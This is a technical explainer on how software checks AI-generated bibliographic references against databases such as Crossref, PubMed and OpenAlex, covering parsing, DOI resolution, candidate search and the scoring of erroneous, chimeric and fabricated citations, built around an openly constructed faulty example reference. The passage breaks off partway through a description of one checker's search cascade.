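# Matching AI-generated references to bibliographic records and scoring partial fabrications

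## What a reference contains and what it can be checked against

A bibliographic reference is a short description of a published work, detailed enough for a reader to find that work and no other. People made mistakes in references long before computers wrote them. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites earlier work in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, add a different problem because they can write references without looking anything up. Such a reference may describe a real work exactly, get a detail wrong, describe a work that doesn't exist, or combine parts of real works with invented ones.

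A reference checker is a program that takes one bibliography entry as a person or a model wrote it (the reference string), searches publication databases for the work, and reports how closely the entry matches the records it finds. It does not assess whether the work supports the claim it is cited for.

The following reference is a constructed example with several faults in it, all of kinds that language models produce:

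> Walters, W. H., and Chen, L. (2022). Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic references generated by ChatGPT. *Scientific Reports*, 12, 14045. DOI: 10.1038/s41537-023-00379-4

Most of the reference comes from a real article, Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), a study of 636 references written by two versions of ChatGPT. The DOI, a code that should link to the article, belongs to Emsley's *ChatGPT* (2023), an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*. Neither article has an author named Chen.

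| Field | Constructed reference | Walters and Wilder | Emsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Walters, W. H.; Chen, L. | Walters, W. H.; Wilder, E. I. | Emsley, R. |
| Title | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic references generated by ChatGPT | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT | ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications |
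| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Venue | Scientific Reports | Scientific Reports | Schizophrenia |
| Volume | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Article number | 14045 | 14045 | 52 |
| DOI | 10.1038/s41537-023-00379-4 | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | 10.1038/s41537-023-00379-4 |

The reference looks ordinary except for its date. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so a reader who remembers that might question a 2022 study of its bibliographies.

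### Fields that identify and fields that locate

The rows of the table are fields, the separate parts of a reference. The title and authors are the most useful fields for identifying a work. Walters and Wilder counted a cited work as real if they found an actual work with the same or nearly the same title and authors, and they treated a wrong journal name as an error in a reference to a real work. The title usually identifies a work better than the authors do, since one author may have written hundreds of papers and few papers share a long title. Walters and Wilder point out that when a model replaces a title word with a synonym, the title becomes less useful as a search string and as a unique label. For example, replacing "citations" with "references" hardly changes the meaning, but it makes a search for the exact phrase fail.

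Year, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), volume, issue and pages mainly help a reader find a work whose identity is already clear. Many articles share a journal and a year, but these fields can still identify a single article in combination. For example, article 14045 in volume 13 of *Scientific Reports* is Walters and Wilder's paper. The constructed reference has the right article number but the wrong volume, so the combination points to a different article or to none.

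Matching should allow for small differences in year, because two people can correctly cite the same work with different years. A journal may post an article online in December and print it the following March, and a preprint (a version that researchers post before a journal has accepted it) may be a year or two older than the published paper.

### Identifiers and what it means to resolve one

An identifier is a code that stands for one work. The standard identifier for scholarly publications is the DOI, or digital object identifier. According to Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier*, the International DOI Foundation manages the system, and registration agencies such as Crossref and DataCite register the DOIs. A DOI has a prefix and a suffix, separated by a slash. Crossref assigns the prefix to a member organisation, typically a publisher, and the member chooses the suffix.

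The suffix in 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 seems to contain a journal code and a year. Crossref advises its members to use suffixes with no readable information instead, because a DOI is permanent and the facts about a publication can change or turn out to be wrong. The DOI system doesn't interpret bibliographic information in the string, according to Crossref's *Constructing your identifiers*. Typographical details matter more. DOIs are not case-sensitive, but the only hyphen allowed is the plain keyboard one, so a DOI that has picked up a longer dash in typesetting can fail to resolve even if the reference is sound.

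Resolving a DOI turns it into a web address. According to the DOI Foundation's *DOI® Resolution Documentation*, the server at doi.org looks up the DOI in a registry called the Handle System and redirects the browser to the web address it finds there. If the registry has no such DOI, the server displays a page headed "DOI Name Not Found". Programs can use the same service and receive a numerical code: 1 for success, 100 for a DOI that does not exist, and 2 for an unexpected error. A checker has to distinguish the last two, because code 100 is evidence against the reference and code 2 shows only that the lookup failed.

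Resolving a DOI doesn't involve the title or authors, so a DOI that resolves shows only that somebody registered that string for something. Crossref warns that a DOI does not signify the value or accuracy of what it locates. The DOI in the constructed reference is a misdirected identifier, meaning that it resolves to a different work from the one the reference describes. Emsley reports in an editorial that when he looked up references ChatGPT had given him, the DOIs led to totally unrelated publications.

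Many medical references include a PMID (PubMed identifier), the number that the US National Library of Medicine gives each entry in its PubMed database. The library assigns these numbers in sequence, according to the University Library Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*, and CSULB Library's *What is PMID?* adds that they do not change and are not reused. Because the numbers run in sequence, a PMID with one wrong digit will probably still belong to some paper, whereas a DOI with one wrong character may well belong to none.

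arXiv, a large preprint server for physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields, numbers its papers itself. Since April 2007 the number has begun with two digits for the year and two for the month, followed by a full stop and a sequence number, which had four digits until the end of 2014 and has had five since. A "v" and a further number may mark the version. Older papers have the name of a subject archive, a slash and seven digits. The arXiv number thus contains a date that a checker can set against the year in the reference, with the tolerance for later journal versions that any year needs. arXiv also gives every paper a DOI, which consists of the prefix 10.48550 and the arXiv number, and it registers these DOIs with DataCite. A checker that queries only Crossref will not find the paper under that DOI, although the DOI resolves.

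### Four databases

A checker compares the reference string with bibliographic records. Each record is a database's structured description of one publication, with separate fields for the title, authors and other details. Most of the relevant records come from four databases.

Crossref's database consists of the descriptions that its members submit when they register DOIs. Crossref's *Stats Page* (2026) lists 186,111,312 records on 25 July 2026, about 3.7 million more than three months earlier. About 125 million of the DOIs are for journals. The rest are for conference papers, book chapters, datasets, preprints, grants and other items. Crossref's *Metadata Retrieval* lists titles, contributors, dates and references among the contents of these records. Members are responsible for updating their records, so a publisher's mistake stays until the publisher corrects it. Abbonato names preprints,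 regional journals and older publications as the likely gaps in coverage. The gap for preprints is partial, since Crossref registers some of them, while arXiv's are registered with DataCite.

PubMed is narrower, covering the life sciences and chiefly biomedicine, so a computer science paper's absence from it is no evidence that the reference is fabricated. PubMed does not include the full text of articles, according to NCBI, the part of the National Library of Medicine (NLM) that runs it. Its core is MEDLINE, a bibliography of journals that NLM mostly selects on the advice of a committee. NLM also adds articles that have appeared ahead of print, manuscripts from authors with US federal health funding, and most of the books on Bookshelf, its online book collection. NLM acknowledges that the number of authors in some records departs from its stated policy, so a reference that lists more authors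 than the PubMed record may be the more accurate of the two.

The Allen Institute for AI maintains Semantic Scholar. According to Abbonato, the database indexes over 200 million papers, separates authors who share a name, and is strong in computer science and biomedicine, which suggests thinner coverage of other fields.

OpenAlex is an open catalogue that gathers records from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and other repositories. CheckIfExist, a free web-based checker, uses OpenAlex, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and Abbonato rates OpenAlex's coverage as the broadest of the three. OpenAlex is particularly strong on open-access and non-English publications, but the quality of its records varies. Agreement between OpenAlex and Crossref is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent databases, because an error that a publisher sent to Crossref, such as a wrong year, may well appear in both.

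### Why some fields come out right and others wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured how often models get each field right from memory. They had nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles, requesting five, ten or fifteen at a time. They checked every field against OpenAlex. Another model with web search then checked the references that did not fully match, in case OpenAlex had not yet indexed the work or held only another version. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

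With fifteen references to a request, the results were these:

| Field | Correct, weakest model | Correct, strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Venue | 12.5% | 38.6% |
| Title | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| Year | 21.5% | 40.6% |
| DOI | 6.4% | 53.5% |

Every model got authors right less often than any other field, at every list length. Venues did worse than titles and years in nearly every case. Chen and colleagues report that this always held, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B, one of the weaker models, got venues right slightly more often than titles in the two longer lists. The "Total" column ranged from 0.4% to 10.5% across all settings. Chen and colleagues don't define "Total", but it is presumably the share of references with every field correct.

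They did not test why author names are wrong so often. Part of the reason is probably that names are harder to guess than the other details. A paper on a current topic has only a few plausible years and conferences, so a model with no exact memory of the paper will often guess the right one. The subject also suggests some of the title's words, which makes near-misses likely as well as exact matches. Nothing in the subject indicates who wrote the paper, and a list of six authors is correct only if all six names are correct.

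A DOI should be harder to guess than a title, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of its DOIs right and only 40.2% of its titles. Chen and colleagues infer that this model has memorised an unusual number of identifiers, but their method allows another explanation. Where a reference had a DOI, they fetched the OpenAlex record for that DOI and compared the other fields with it. If the model gave a paper a real DOI that belonged to a different one, the DOI would look right and the title and authors would look wrong, unless the web search corrected the error.

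Errors in different fields also look distinct in a model's internal activations. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to predict whether a given field was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. The separation was weaker in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B. This doesn't make the errors statistically independent, since a model is presumably more likely to get every field right for a famous paper, but it is a reason to check the authors even when the title is correct.

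The first two references in a list were the most reliable. Accuracy dropped at the third and then stayed roughly level. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, title accuracy ranged from nearly zero on some topics to over 90% on others. Citation style made no measurable difference. All of these figures come from models of 8 to 32 billion parameters that wrote about computer science without search, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for larger commercial systems or other disciplines. The ranking of bibliographic fields also depends on what one counts. Walters and Wilder found wrong numbers more often than wrong names, but only among works whose title and authors already nearly matched.

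### Why "found" is not a verdict

Suppose a checker has to report only whether the constructed reference exists. A search for the exact title finds nothing, a looser search finds Walters and Wilder, and the DOI leads to Emsley. All three results are correct, but each suggests a different answer. "Not found" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that nobody wrote the work, that the database does not cover it, or that the lookup failed.

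Real problem references are just as varied. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, put together 104 references from three scholarly documents and judged 33 of them problematic by hand. The faults included incorrect titles, authors and venues that did not match, DOIs that were wrong or failed to resolve, and references that could not be verified at all. A checker that is to tell such cases apart needs five steps:

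1. Parse. The checker splits the reference string into fields and cleans them, for instance by repairing a dash in a DOI.
2. Search. It queries one or more databases with the identifier, the title or the whole string. The records that come back as possible matches are candidates. The constructed reference yields one candidate through its title and another through its DOI.
3. Compare. It sets each field beside the same field of each candidate and usually computes a similarity score, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) for how alike two strings are. Nine of the ten words in the constructed title agree with Walters and Wilder's.
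4. Decide. It combines the comparisons into a verdict, often with a threshold, the score at which the verdict changes.
5. Classify. It names the kind of problem. An erroneous reference still points to one identifiable real work but has one or more wrong fields. A chimeric reference joins elements of one or more real works with invented or mismatched ones, and for a fully fabricated reference no real work can be identified as the source. If the checker could neither confirm nor refute the reference, it is unresolved. The constructed reference, with its invented co-author and another paper's DOI, lies near the border between erroneous and chimeric, and its label depends on where a classification draws that line.

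## Splitting the reference string into fields

How much work parsing takes depends on the form in which the reference arrives. The easiest form is BibTeX, a file format in which people who use the typesetting system LaTeX keep their references. The constructed reference would look like this:

```
@article{walters2022,
  author  = {Walters, W. H. and Chen, L.},
  title   = {Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic
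             references generated by {ChatGPT}},
  journal = {Scientific Reports},
  year    = {2022},
  volume  = {12},
  pages   = {14045},
  doi     = {10.1038/s41537-023-00379-4}
}
```

Every field already has a label, so the parser only has to read the values and clean out the LaTeX commands. The inner braces around "ChatGPT" only protect its capitals. The surname İlter can appear as `{\.I}lter`, and if the parser deletes the whole group in braces, it is left with "lter", which matches no author. An underscore in a DOI often appears as `\_`, and the DOI won't resolve until the parser removes the backslash.

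The same reference pasted from a chatbot has no labels, only punctuation and word order. References in a PDF are even harder to split, because the file stores characters and their positions on the page, usually without marking where one reference ends and the next begins. The program has to find the bibliography, put its lines in reading order and cut them into entries before it can split any entry into fields. A scanned page also needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters.

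These extra steps reduce accuracy. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested their checker, CiteTracer, on nearly the same references in BibTeX and in PDFs. It passed 94.3% of the sound references from BibTeX and 90.9% of those from PDFs. Their results for another checker, Hallucinator, cover 2,179 references from BibTeX but only 1,379 from PDFs, presumably because its PDF parser failed to extract the others.

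### Hand-written rules and trained parsers

A rule-based parser applies hand-written patterns, usually regular expressions, which are a notation for describing text. A few rules are enough for the constructed reference. Everything before a four-digit number in brackets is the author list, and the number is the year. The title runs from there to the next full stop. The venue runs to the next comma, and the volume and article number follow. Anything that starts with "10." and contains a slash is the DOI.

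These rules fail when the citation style changes. Many engineering journals put the title in quotation marks and the year at the end without brackets, so the first rule matches nothing. If the title ends in a question mark, the second rule runs on into the journal name. Some parsers therefore keep a template for each known style, and others look up fragments of the string in lists of journal titles and surnames.

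Tkaczyk, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning vs. Rules and Out-of-the-Box vs. Retrained*, compared ten open-source parsers for a project that had to process about 500,000 documents, mostly on chemistry. The values that rule-based and trained tools returned were correct about equally often, with a precision of 0.76 and 0.77, but the rule-based tools recovered only 22% of the values they should have found, against 66% for the trained ones. The best tool without retraining was GROBID, with an F1 of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and the share of values recovered into one number between 0 and 1). Retraining it on the project's own references raised that to 0.92. The comparison is less informative about titles, the field a checker relies on most, because the project's client didn't need them.

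GROBID learns from references in which people have labelled the parts. It cuts the string into small pieces called tokens, gives each token a label, and joins neighbouring tokens that have the same label. On the constructed reference a correct labelling would be:

| Tokens | Label |
|---|---|
| Walters; Chen | surname |
| W. H.; L. | first name |
| 2022 | year |
| Fabrication and errors … by ChatGPT | title |
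| Scientific Reports | journal |
| 12 | volume |
| 14045 | page |
| 10.1038/s41537-023-00379-4 | DOI |
| commas, brackets, "and" | other |

The number 14045 could be a page or part of an identifier, but after a journal name and a volume number, it is much more likely to be a page or article number. GROBID's default method, a conditional random field, uses this context by taking neighbouring labels into account. Users can switch to neural networks, which are slower but more accurate. According to GROBID's *Introduction*, the neural version reaches an F1 of 0.95 on the fields of isolated references and about 0.87 when starting from 1,943 biomedical PDFs.

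### Parsing with a language model

A language model can split the reference string into fields without style rules or specially labelled training data. The checker sends it the string with an instruction to return named fields in a fixed format. For the constructed reference, the output should contain the same values as the BibTeX entry.

Whether this works better than GROBID depends on the references. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello, 2026) tests GROBID and seven language models on three collections of reference strings. The table lists the F1 scores, which include partial credit for near-matches.

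| Collection | GROBID | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| English journal articles, many disciplines | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Social science papers, mostly German | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Historical works on Venice, mostly Italian | 0.69 | 0.80 |

GROBID had an advantage on the first collection because the tested version was trained on closely related references. It did worst on German papers that give their references only in footnotes, where it scored 0.44 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.78. When the systems had to find the footnote references as well as parse them, GROBID's score fell to 0.16 and Qwen3-VL-32B's to 0.60.

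Some of the language models labelled identifiers as page ranges. DeepSeek-V3.1 often hit an output limit on long bibliographies, which cut off its answer and left it unreadable. Splitting the work into shorter tasks helped. When Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-Small-3.2-24B first copy out the references and then parse them, its F1 on the mostly German papers rose from 0.56 to 0.81.

*Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* (sarin and Alperin, 2025) favours language models more strongly. On 2,000 references from preprints and published articles, GROBID got 66.7% of titles right, and the worst of eleven small language models scored almost nine percentage points higher. The 66.7% is far below GROBID's own figure, although the two tests used different references and scoring. A checker's developer would have to test a parser on the kind of bibliography the checker will process.

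CiteTracer uses an OCR model to find and transcribe each entry on the page, then gives a language model the transcription and a cropped image of the entry. Li and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by comparing three versions that shared the same OCR and the same division into entries. The first parsed the text with rules alone. The second had a language model parse the text again, which raised accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2% for author fields, from 92.0% to 99.7% for venues, and from 93.5% to 99.8% for volumes. The third added the page image, which raised accuracy from 96.5% to 98.5% for titles and from 93.1% to 96.5% for identifiers, with the largest gains on the densest layouts.

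The second gain is smaller, but a single misread character makes an identifier wrong, so a checker that misreads 3.5% of identifiers will report errors in correct DOIs. The ablation presumably used the PDFs that Li and colleagues produced for their benchmark, in five current bibliography styles, so accuracy is probably lower on old scans or crowded footnotes.

### Lost spaces, split entries and damaged DOIs

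Many parsing errors come from faults already in the input text. Tkaczyk and colleagues list missing spaces, extra spaces inside words and misread characters among the usual ones. If the constructed title comes out of a PDF as "Fabricationanderrorsinthebibliographicreferences", a reader can still make it out, but a search engine that matches separate words finds nothing.

A reference may also start at the bottom of one column and end at the top of the next. A parser that treats the halves as separate entries produces one with authors and half a title and another with a journal and a DOI, and both look like bad references. CiteTracer uses a language model to find these split references and merge them before returning the fields.

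DOIs are especially easy to damage. In 2015 Crossref recommended a short pattern for recognising them:

```
/^10.\d{4,9}/[-._;()/:A-Z0-9]+$/i
```

The DOI pattern accepts "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then any run of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. According to Crossref's *DOIs and matching regular expressions*, it matched 74.4 million of the 74.9 million DOIs Crossref had seen. Most of the exceptions date from Crossref's early days.

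The `^` and `$` require the whole string to be a DOI. To find a DOI inside a reference, a programmer has to remove them, and the match then continues until the first character that isn't permitted. Full stops are permitted, so if a DOI ends a sentence, the match includes the full stop. If the space after the DOI is missing, the match also includes the next word.

The opposite error occurs when the pattern reaches a character it doesn't accept, such as a line break. If a line in the constructed reference ends after the second hyphen of the DOI, the pattern returns `10.1038/s41537-023-` and drops the rest. Rejoining the lines may not help, because many programs delete a hyphen at the end of a line as if it divided a word. That would produce another incorrect DOI, `10.1038/s41537-02300379-4`.

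A damaged DOI usually isn't registered, so doi.org returns code 100, as it does for an invented DOI. Before counting that against the reference, a checker should try the DOI without its final punctuation and with the line-end hyphen restored, and also search for the title.

### When the parser corrects the mistake

A language model can also return a value that was never in the reference. Li and colleagues report that the parsers in existing checkers occasionally invent fields. For a checker, a correct value that isn't in the reference is worse than a random one. A model trained on Walters and Wilder's article might parse the constructed reference and return "Wilder, E. I." instead of "Chen, L.", "citations" instead of "references", and 2023 instead of 2022. All three fields would then match the database, and the checker would miss the errors.

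Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at catching this. In a sound reference the printed and remembered values are the same, so a model that ignores the text and relies on memory scores full marks. Lenient scoring can also hide the problem. sarin and Alperin counted a title as correct if it was within ten single-character edits of the right answer, which is enough to change "references" to "citations". CiteTracer's ablation appears to have used the benchmark's deliberately altered references. If so, its result is more reassuring, because silent corrections can't account for more than the 1.8% of author fields that the language model got wrong.

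One safeguard is to check that each field the parser returns appears in the reference string. When sarin and Alperin used a language model to copy references out of articles, a program similarly confirmed that each copied reference appeared in the article. A field-level check would reject "Wilder", which does not occur in the constructed reference. The comparison has to ignore line breaks and differences in spacing. It also needs an exception for parsers that see the page image, since these may rightly correct a letter that the OCR misread. The check can't catch a value that is in the text but that the parser has mislabeled.

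CiteTracer partly addresses the problem by instructing its language model to leave a field empty when uncertain and to keep "et al." as the last item in the author list. Without that marker, a later comparison would treat a deliberately shortened list as one with missing authors.

GROBID can make the same kind of correction through a feature called consolidation, which sends the parsed reference to Crossref or a similar service. GROBID's *Consolidation* says the feature is meant to "correct and complement" the extracted fields, which helps in building a catalogue but makes errors harder to find. By default, GROBID accepts a Crossref result if the first author's surname is similar enough. "Walters" would pass that test, so the real article's co-author, year and volume could replace the wrong ones in the constructed reference. An older page of GROBID's documentation lists one setting that turns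 consolidation off and another that adds only the DOI. The output also labels each reference as "consolidated" or "extracted", so a checker can tell whether the fields may have come from an outside service.

Empty fields are safer than invented ones, but only if the later steps handle them properly. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on the website AtomGPT.org with 100 references that people had confirmed as fabricated. Its language model found authors in only 78 of them. When the author field was empty, the checker used the title's similarity score in its place, so a reference with a convincing title benefited when the parser missed its authors. The checker marked six fabrications as verified, including two with no parsed authors. Neralla and colleagues also warn that running the same reference again can produce different fields and sometimes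 a different verdict.

### Sorting out what cannot be checked

Some entries have no database record even if the parser reads them perfectly. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, sorts references after parsing so that its citation checker doesn't search for such entries. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, describe three routes:

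- **Formally verifiable** references have structured parts such as authors and a title. Journal articles, books and conference papers normally take this route, and the constructed reference would too.
- References that **require reasoning** lack that structure or name a very well-known source, such as the Bible or a widely used database.
- **Non-checkable** references include "Ibid.", unpublished manuscripts, private letters and sources that nobody has digitised. The checker labels them "unknown" and does not search for them.

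Over 85% of the 98 references in GPTZero's harder test set took the first route. The company chose those references for their difficulty, so the share in an ordinary bibliography may differ, and it will certainly vary by field. The German papers in Zhu and colleagues' test contain many footnotes with only "Ebd." (the German "ibid.") or "a.a.O." (the equivalent of "op. cit."). A program can check these only after identifying the earlier reference each one points to.

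The third route avoids false alarms, but it can also let invented sources through. A model can make up an unpublished manuscript as easily as a journal article. The "unknown" label is then correct but leaves the fabrication undetected, so a person has to check any "unknown" entry that matters.

### A 17% phantom rate that came from parsing

İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, first reported a serious problem in the literature on AI, then found in a revised version that the checking had produced almost all of it. Version 1, from January 2026, extracted 5,514 references from the PDFs of 50 survey papers on large language models and generative AI that had appeared on arXiv since September 2024. It reported that 939 of the references (17.0%) could not be resolved to any digital object, and it called these phantoms.

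The revised version found that none of the 939 was fabricated. It read the references from the papers' LaTeX source instead of their PDFs, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25%). The first version's rate was more than a hundred times as high. If both versions cover the same papers, the PDF extraction also missed a large share of the references.

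In version 1, the program first looked for a DOI or arXiv number and counted the reference as valid if that resolved. Otherwise, it searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar, gave the best result a similarity score from 0 to 100, and labelled the reference a phantom if the score was below 50. The score falls with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, relative to the length of the longer string.

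Version 1 describes no step that separates the title from the rest of the reference. If the program compared the whole string with a database title, a perfect reference could fail. The constructed reference has 176 characters and its title has 75, so an exact copy of the title would score 43 against the full string. Of the 939 phantoms, 737 scored between 25 and 50. Even in version 1, İlter attributed these to damaged text from the PDFs, but still included them in the 17%.

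Lost spaces were part of that damage. A filter set aside strings in which spaces made up less than 10% of the characters, compared with 15 to 18% in normal English. A reference that had lost a third of its spaces would still have passed the filter and gone on to the comparison.

Another 154 phantoms had a DOI that didn't resolve. The abstract of version 1 described them as invented identifiers attached to valid titles. But 29 of these DOIs stopped at `10.48550/ar`, the beginning of an arXiv DOI, and four stopped at `10.18653/v1/2024.`, so at least these 33 were truncated. The results also list an average similarity of zero for this group, with a note that there was no fallback match. The program evidently never confirmed that the titles were valid, and a title search might have found many of the cited papers.

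The remaining 48 phantoms, 0.9% of all references, scored below 25, and version 1 classified them as pure hallucinations. The revision no longer counted these as fabricated either. Version 1 had given a confidence interval of 16.0 to 18.0% for its phantom rate, but that interval covers only sampling variation, not parser errors. Version 1 had also described 17% as probably too low, because some of the 1,780 unresolved references might be invalid too, and had given an adjusted rate of 26.7%.

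The method could also count an incorrect reference as valid. The DOI in the constructed reference resolves to Emsley's editorial, so version 1 would have accepted the reference without checking its title or authors.

Fabrications were so rare in these papers that even a good parser would make more mistakes than there were fabrications. CiteTracer's best version got 1.5% of titles wrong, about ten times İlter's revised fabrication rate. In a collection like this one, most references with no matching title would probably be parsing errors, so a checker should go back to the original text before calling any of them fabricated.

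## Searching the databases for candidate records

A checker can find candidate records in a database by looking up an identifier or by searching for the words in the reference. An identifier lookup returns one record or nothing, while a text search returns a ranked list that usually contains at least one record even if the cited work doesn't exist.

The constructed reference needs both, because a checker that looked up only its DOI would compare it with Emsley's editorial alone and find almost every field wrong.

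### Looking up an identifier

Programs search the databases through APIs (application programming interfaces), web services that return machine-readable data. According to Crossref's *REST API*, a request for `/works/` followed by a DOI returns the record for that DOI. Adding `/agency` returns the name of the agency that registered the DOI, such as Crossref or DataCite.

The agency request is useful after a failed lookup because Crossref's service returns code 404, "not found", for any DOI it has no record of, including DOIs from other agencies. Crossref therefore advises programs to check the agency before they try again. Without that check, a computer science bibliography full of arXiv DOIs could look full of invented ones. Crossref also sees many errors from programs that don't encode DOIs properly. Some characters that can occur in a DOI, such as "#", have a special meaning in a web address,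 so the program has to replace them with codes before it sends the request.

Semantic Scholar's lookup service accepts several kinds of identifier, each marked by a prefix such as `DOI:`, `ARXIV:` or `PMID:`. To retrieve a PubMed record, a checker can send the record's PMID to the E-utilities, NCBI's programs for searching its databases.

### Searching for the text

Crossref's parameter for reference searches is `query.bibliographic`. It accepts all or part of a reference string and searches titles, authors, publication years and ISSNs (journal identifiers), according to Crossref's *Ticket of the month* (2022). A record doesn't have to contain every word, so a search for "island", "biogeography" and "Wilson" returns works with any of the three and lists those with all three first. Each result has a relevance score, which determines its place in the list.

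Crossref recommends sending the reference in the single parameter, even when the parser has already split out the author, journal and date, because extra parameters and filters usually make the search slower and less accurate. For the constructed reference, a filter for works from 2022 would exclude Walters and Wilder's 2023 article, the one record that the search needs to find. Crossref also recommends asking for two results, so that the program can spot a tie for first place. A program that does its own ranking should ask for five, since a match is very unlikely to be further down.

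The other databases have their own search services:

| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref bibliographic query | All or part of a reference string | Ranked records with relevance scores |
| Semantic Scholar title match | A title | The record with the closest title and a match score, or code 404 |
| PubMed ESearch | Search terms, with field labels if wanted | A list of PMIDs |
| PubMed ECitMatch | Journal, year, volume, first page and author | A PMID |
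| OpenAlex semantic search | Text of up to 2,000 characters | The works closest in meaning, with relevance scores |

ESearch and ECitMatch are part of the E-utilities. ESearch returns only record ID numbers, so the checker needs a second request to get the records. ECitMatch doesn't use the title, so it is useful for citation styles that leave titles out. It would probably find nothing for the constructed reference, which has the wrong year and volume.

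OpenAlex has a keyword search as well as the semantic one. For the semantic search, a language model turns the title and abstract of every work into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents their meaning. OpenAlex's *Semantic search* explains that the service converts the query in the same way and returns the works whose numbers are closest. This should help when the model that generated a reference has replaced a title word with a synonym, as in the constructed reference. It should also return convincing matches for an invented title on a real subject, since many real titles will be close to it in meaning.

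### Why the top result may be the wrong work

*Incorrect DOI Retrieved via Crossref RESTful API*, a post by Perumal N. on Crossref's forum, describes a script's search for a 2008 article on welding steel from *Transactions of the China Welding Institution*. The script searched for the full reference, took the first result and printed its DOI, which appeared to belong to a different work. Neither Google nor Crossref's Simple Text Query, a web form for finding the DOIs of references, found a DOI for the article.

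A member of Crossref's staff said that the bibliographic query always returns the closest records it can find, and that the user has to compare them with the reference. Even a search for an invented title will therefore return results. The relevance score only ranks the records and can't show whether the cited work is among them.

Simple Text Query avoids some of these errors because it returns no match when the best result scores below a minimum or when several results are equally good. It also splits the reference into fields and compares them separately. A program that uses the API needs its own minimum score, and the best value depends on the references.

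The first search result may be the wrong work even when the database contains the right one. Tkaczyk (2019), in *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured*, tested matching on references that publishers had split into fields before sending them to Crossref. The right record was usually near the top of the results but often not first. One likely reason is that 76% of such references had no article title.

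Many systems treat the search and the decision as separate tasks. Fatcat, the Internet Archive's catalogue of research publications, took this approach in a design proposal, *2020 fuzzy matching* (2020). The search may return false matches as long as it doesn't miss the right record. A separate step, in which correctness matters more than speed, checks whether two records describe the same work.

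### Search-based matching with validation

Crossref developed a method of this kind for its own use. Publishers send it the reference lists of their articles, and in 2019, 71% of the references it could analyse came without a DOI. Crossref tries to find the missing DOIs. Its older method parsed each reference and compared the fields with its records. The newer one, search-based matching with validation, needs no parser. Crossref's *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match* describes how it works:

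1. Search for the whole reference string.
2. Divide each result's relevance score by the length of the string, and keep the results above a threshold as candidates. Without the division, one threshold can't suit both long and short references.
3. Give each candidate a second score. This depends on the relevance score and on whether details from the record, such as the year, volume, issue, pages and first author's surname, appear in the reference string.
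4. Return the candidate with the highest second score if it passes another threshold. Otherwise, return nothing.

For the constructed reference, the search should return Walters and Wilder's article as a candidate. The surname "Walters" and the article number 14045 appear in the string, but the year 2023 and volume 13 don't. Whether the article passes would depend on the weights and the threshold. Emsley's editorial would score poorly because its author, year and volume are absent from the string.

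In December 2018, Tkaczyk tested the methods on 2,000 real reference strings from Crossref's records, none of which had a DOI from the publisher. Precision is the share of returned matches that were correct, and recall is the share of correct matches that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse, then compare fields | 0.990 | 0.869 | 0.925 |
| First search result, if above a threshold | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
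| First search result, with the score divided by length | 0.771 | 0.912 | 0.836 |
| Search with validation | 0.981 | 0.946 | 0.963 |

Nearly a quarter of the matches were wrong when the program accepted the first result on its length-adjusted score, but fewer than one in fifty were wrong with validation. In 2019, search with validation had an F1 of 0.966 on 2,000 structured references, against 0.959 for the older method. An earlier test, in November 2018, used reference strings that a program generated from Crossref's records. Search with validation found 79% of those matches and the older method found 42%, but Tkaczyk considered the real strings a better guide to performance in use.

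For a checker, the most useful result of the 2018 test is how the method handled the 806 references with no Crossref record. It correctly returned nothing for 791 and matched the other 15, about 1.9%, to other works. Invented references may be harder to reject, since Tkaczyk's sample presumably contained mostly real works that Crossref didn't cover. A reference that a model has assembled from parts of a real paper resembles that paper's record more closely than a reference to an unrelated unindexed report would.

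The method also tolerates mistakes, as it should when the aim is to link references to papers. It matched a reference with page 533 to a record with page S33, and it matched another reference whose title was missing a word. A checker can use the method to choose a candidate record but then has to compare every field, because a matched reference can still contain errors.

### Cascades and when to stop

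Most checkers search several databases because no single one covers everything. Searching all of them for every reference is slow and puts unnecessary load on the services, so many checkers use a cascade, starting with sources that are specific or quick to query and moving to more general ones only if necessary.

CiteTracer, the checker that Li and colleagues built, has four stages:

1. It looks in a cache, which starts with a copy of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and grows as the checker confirms more references.
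2. It follows any DOI, arXiv link or other web address in the reference.
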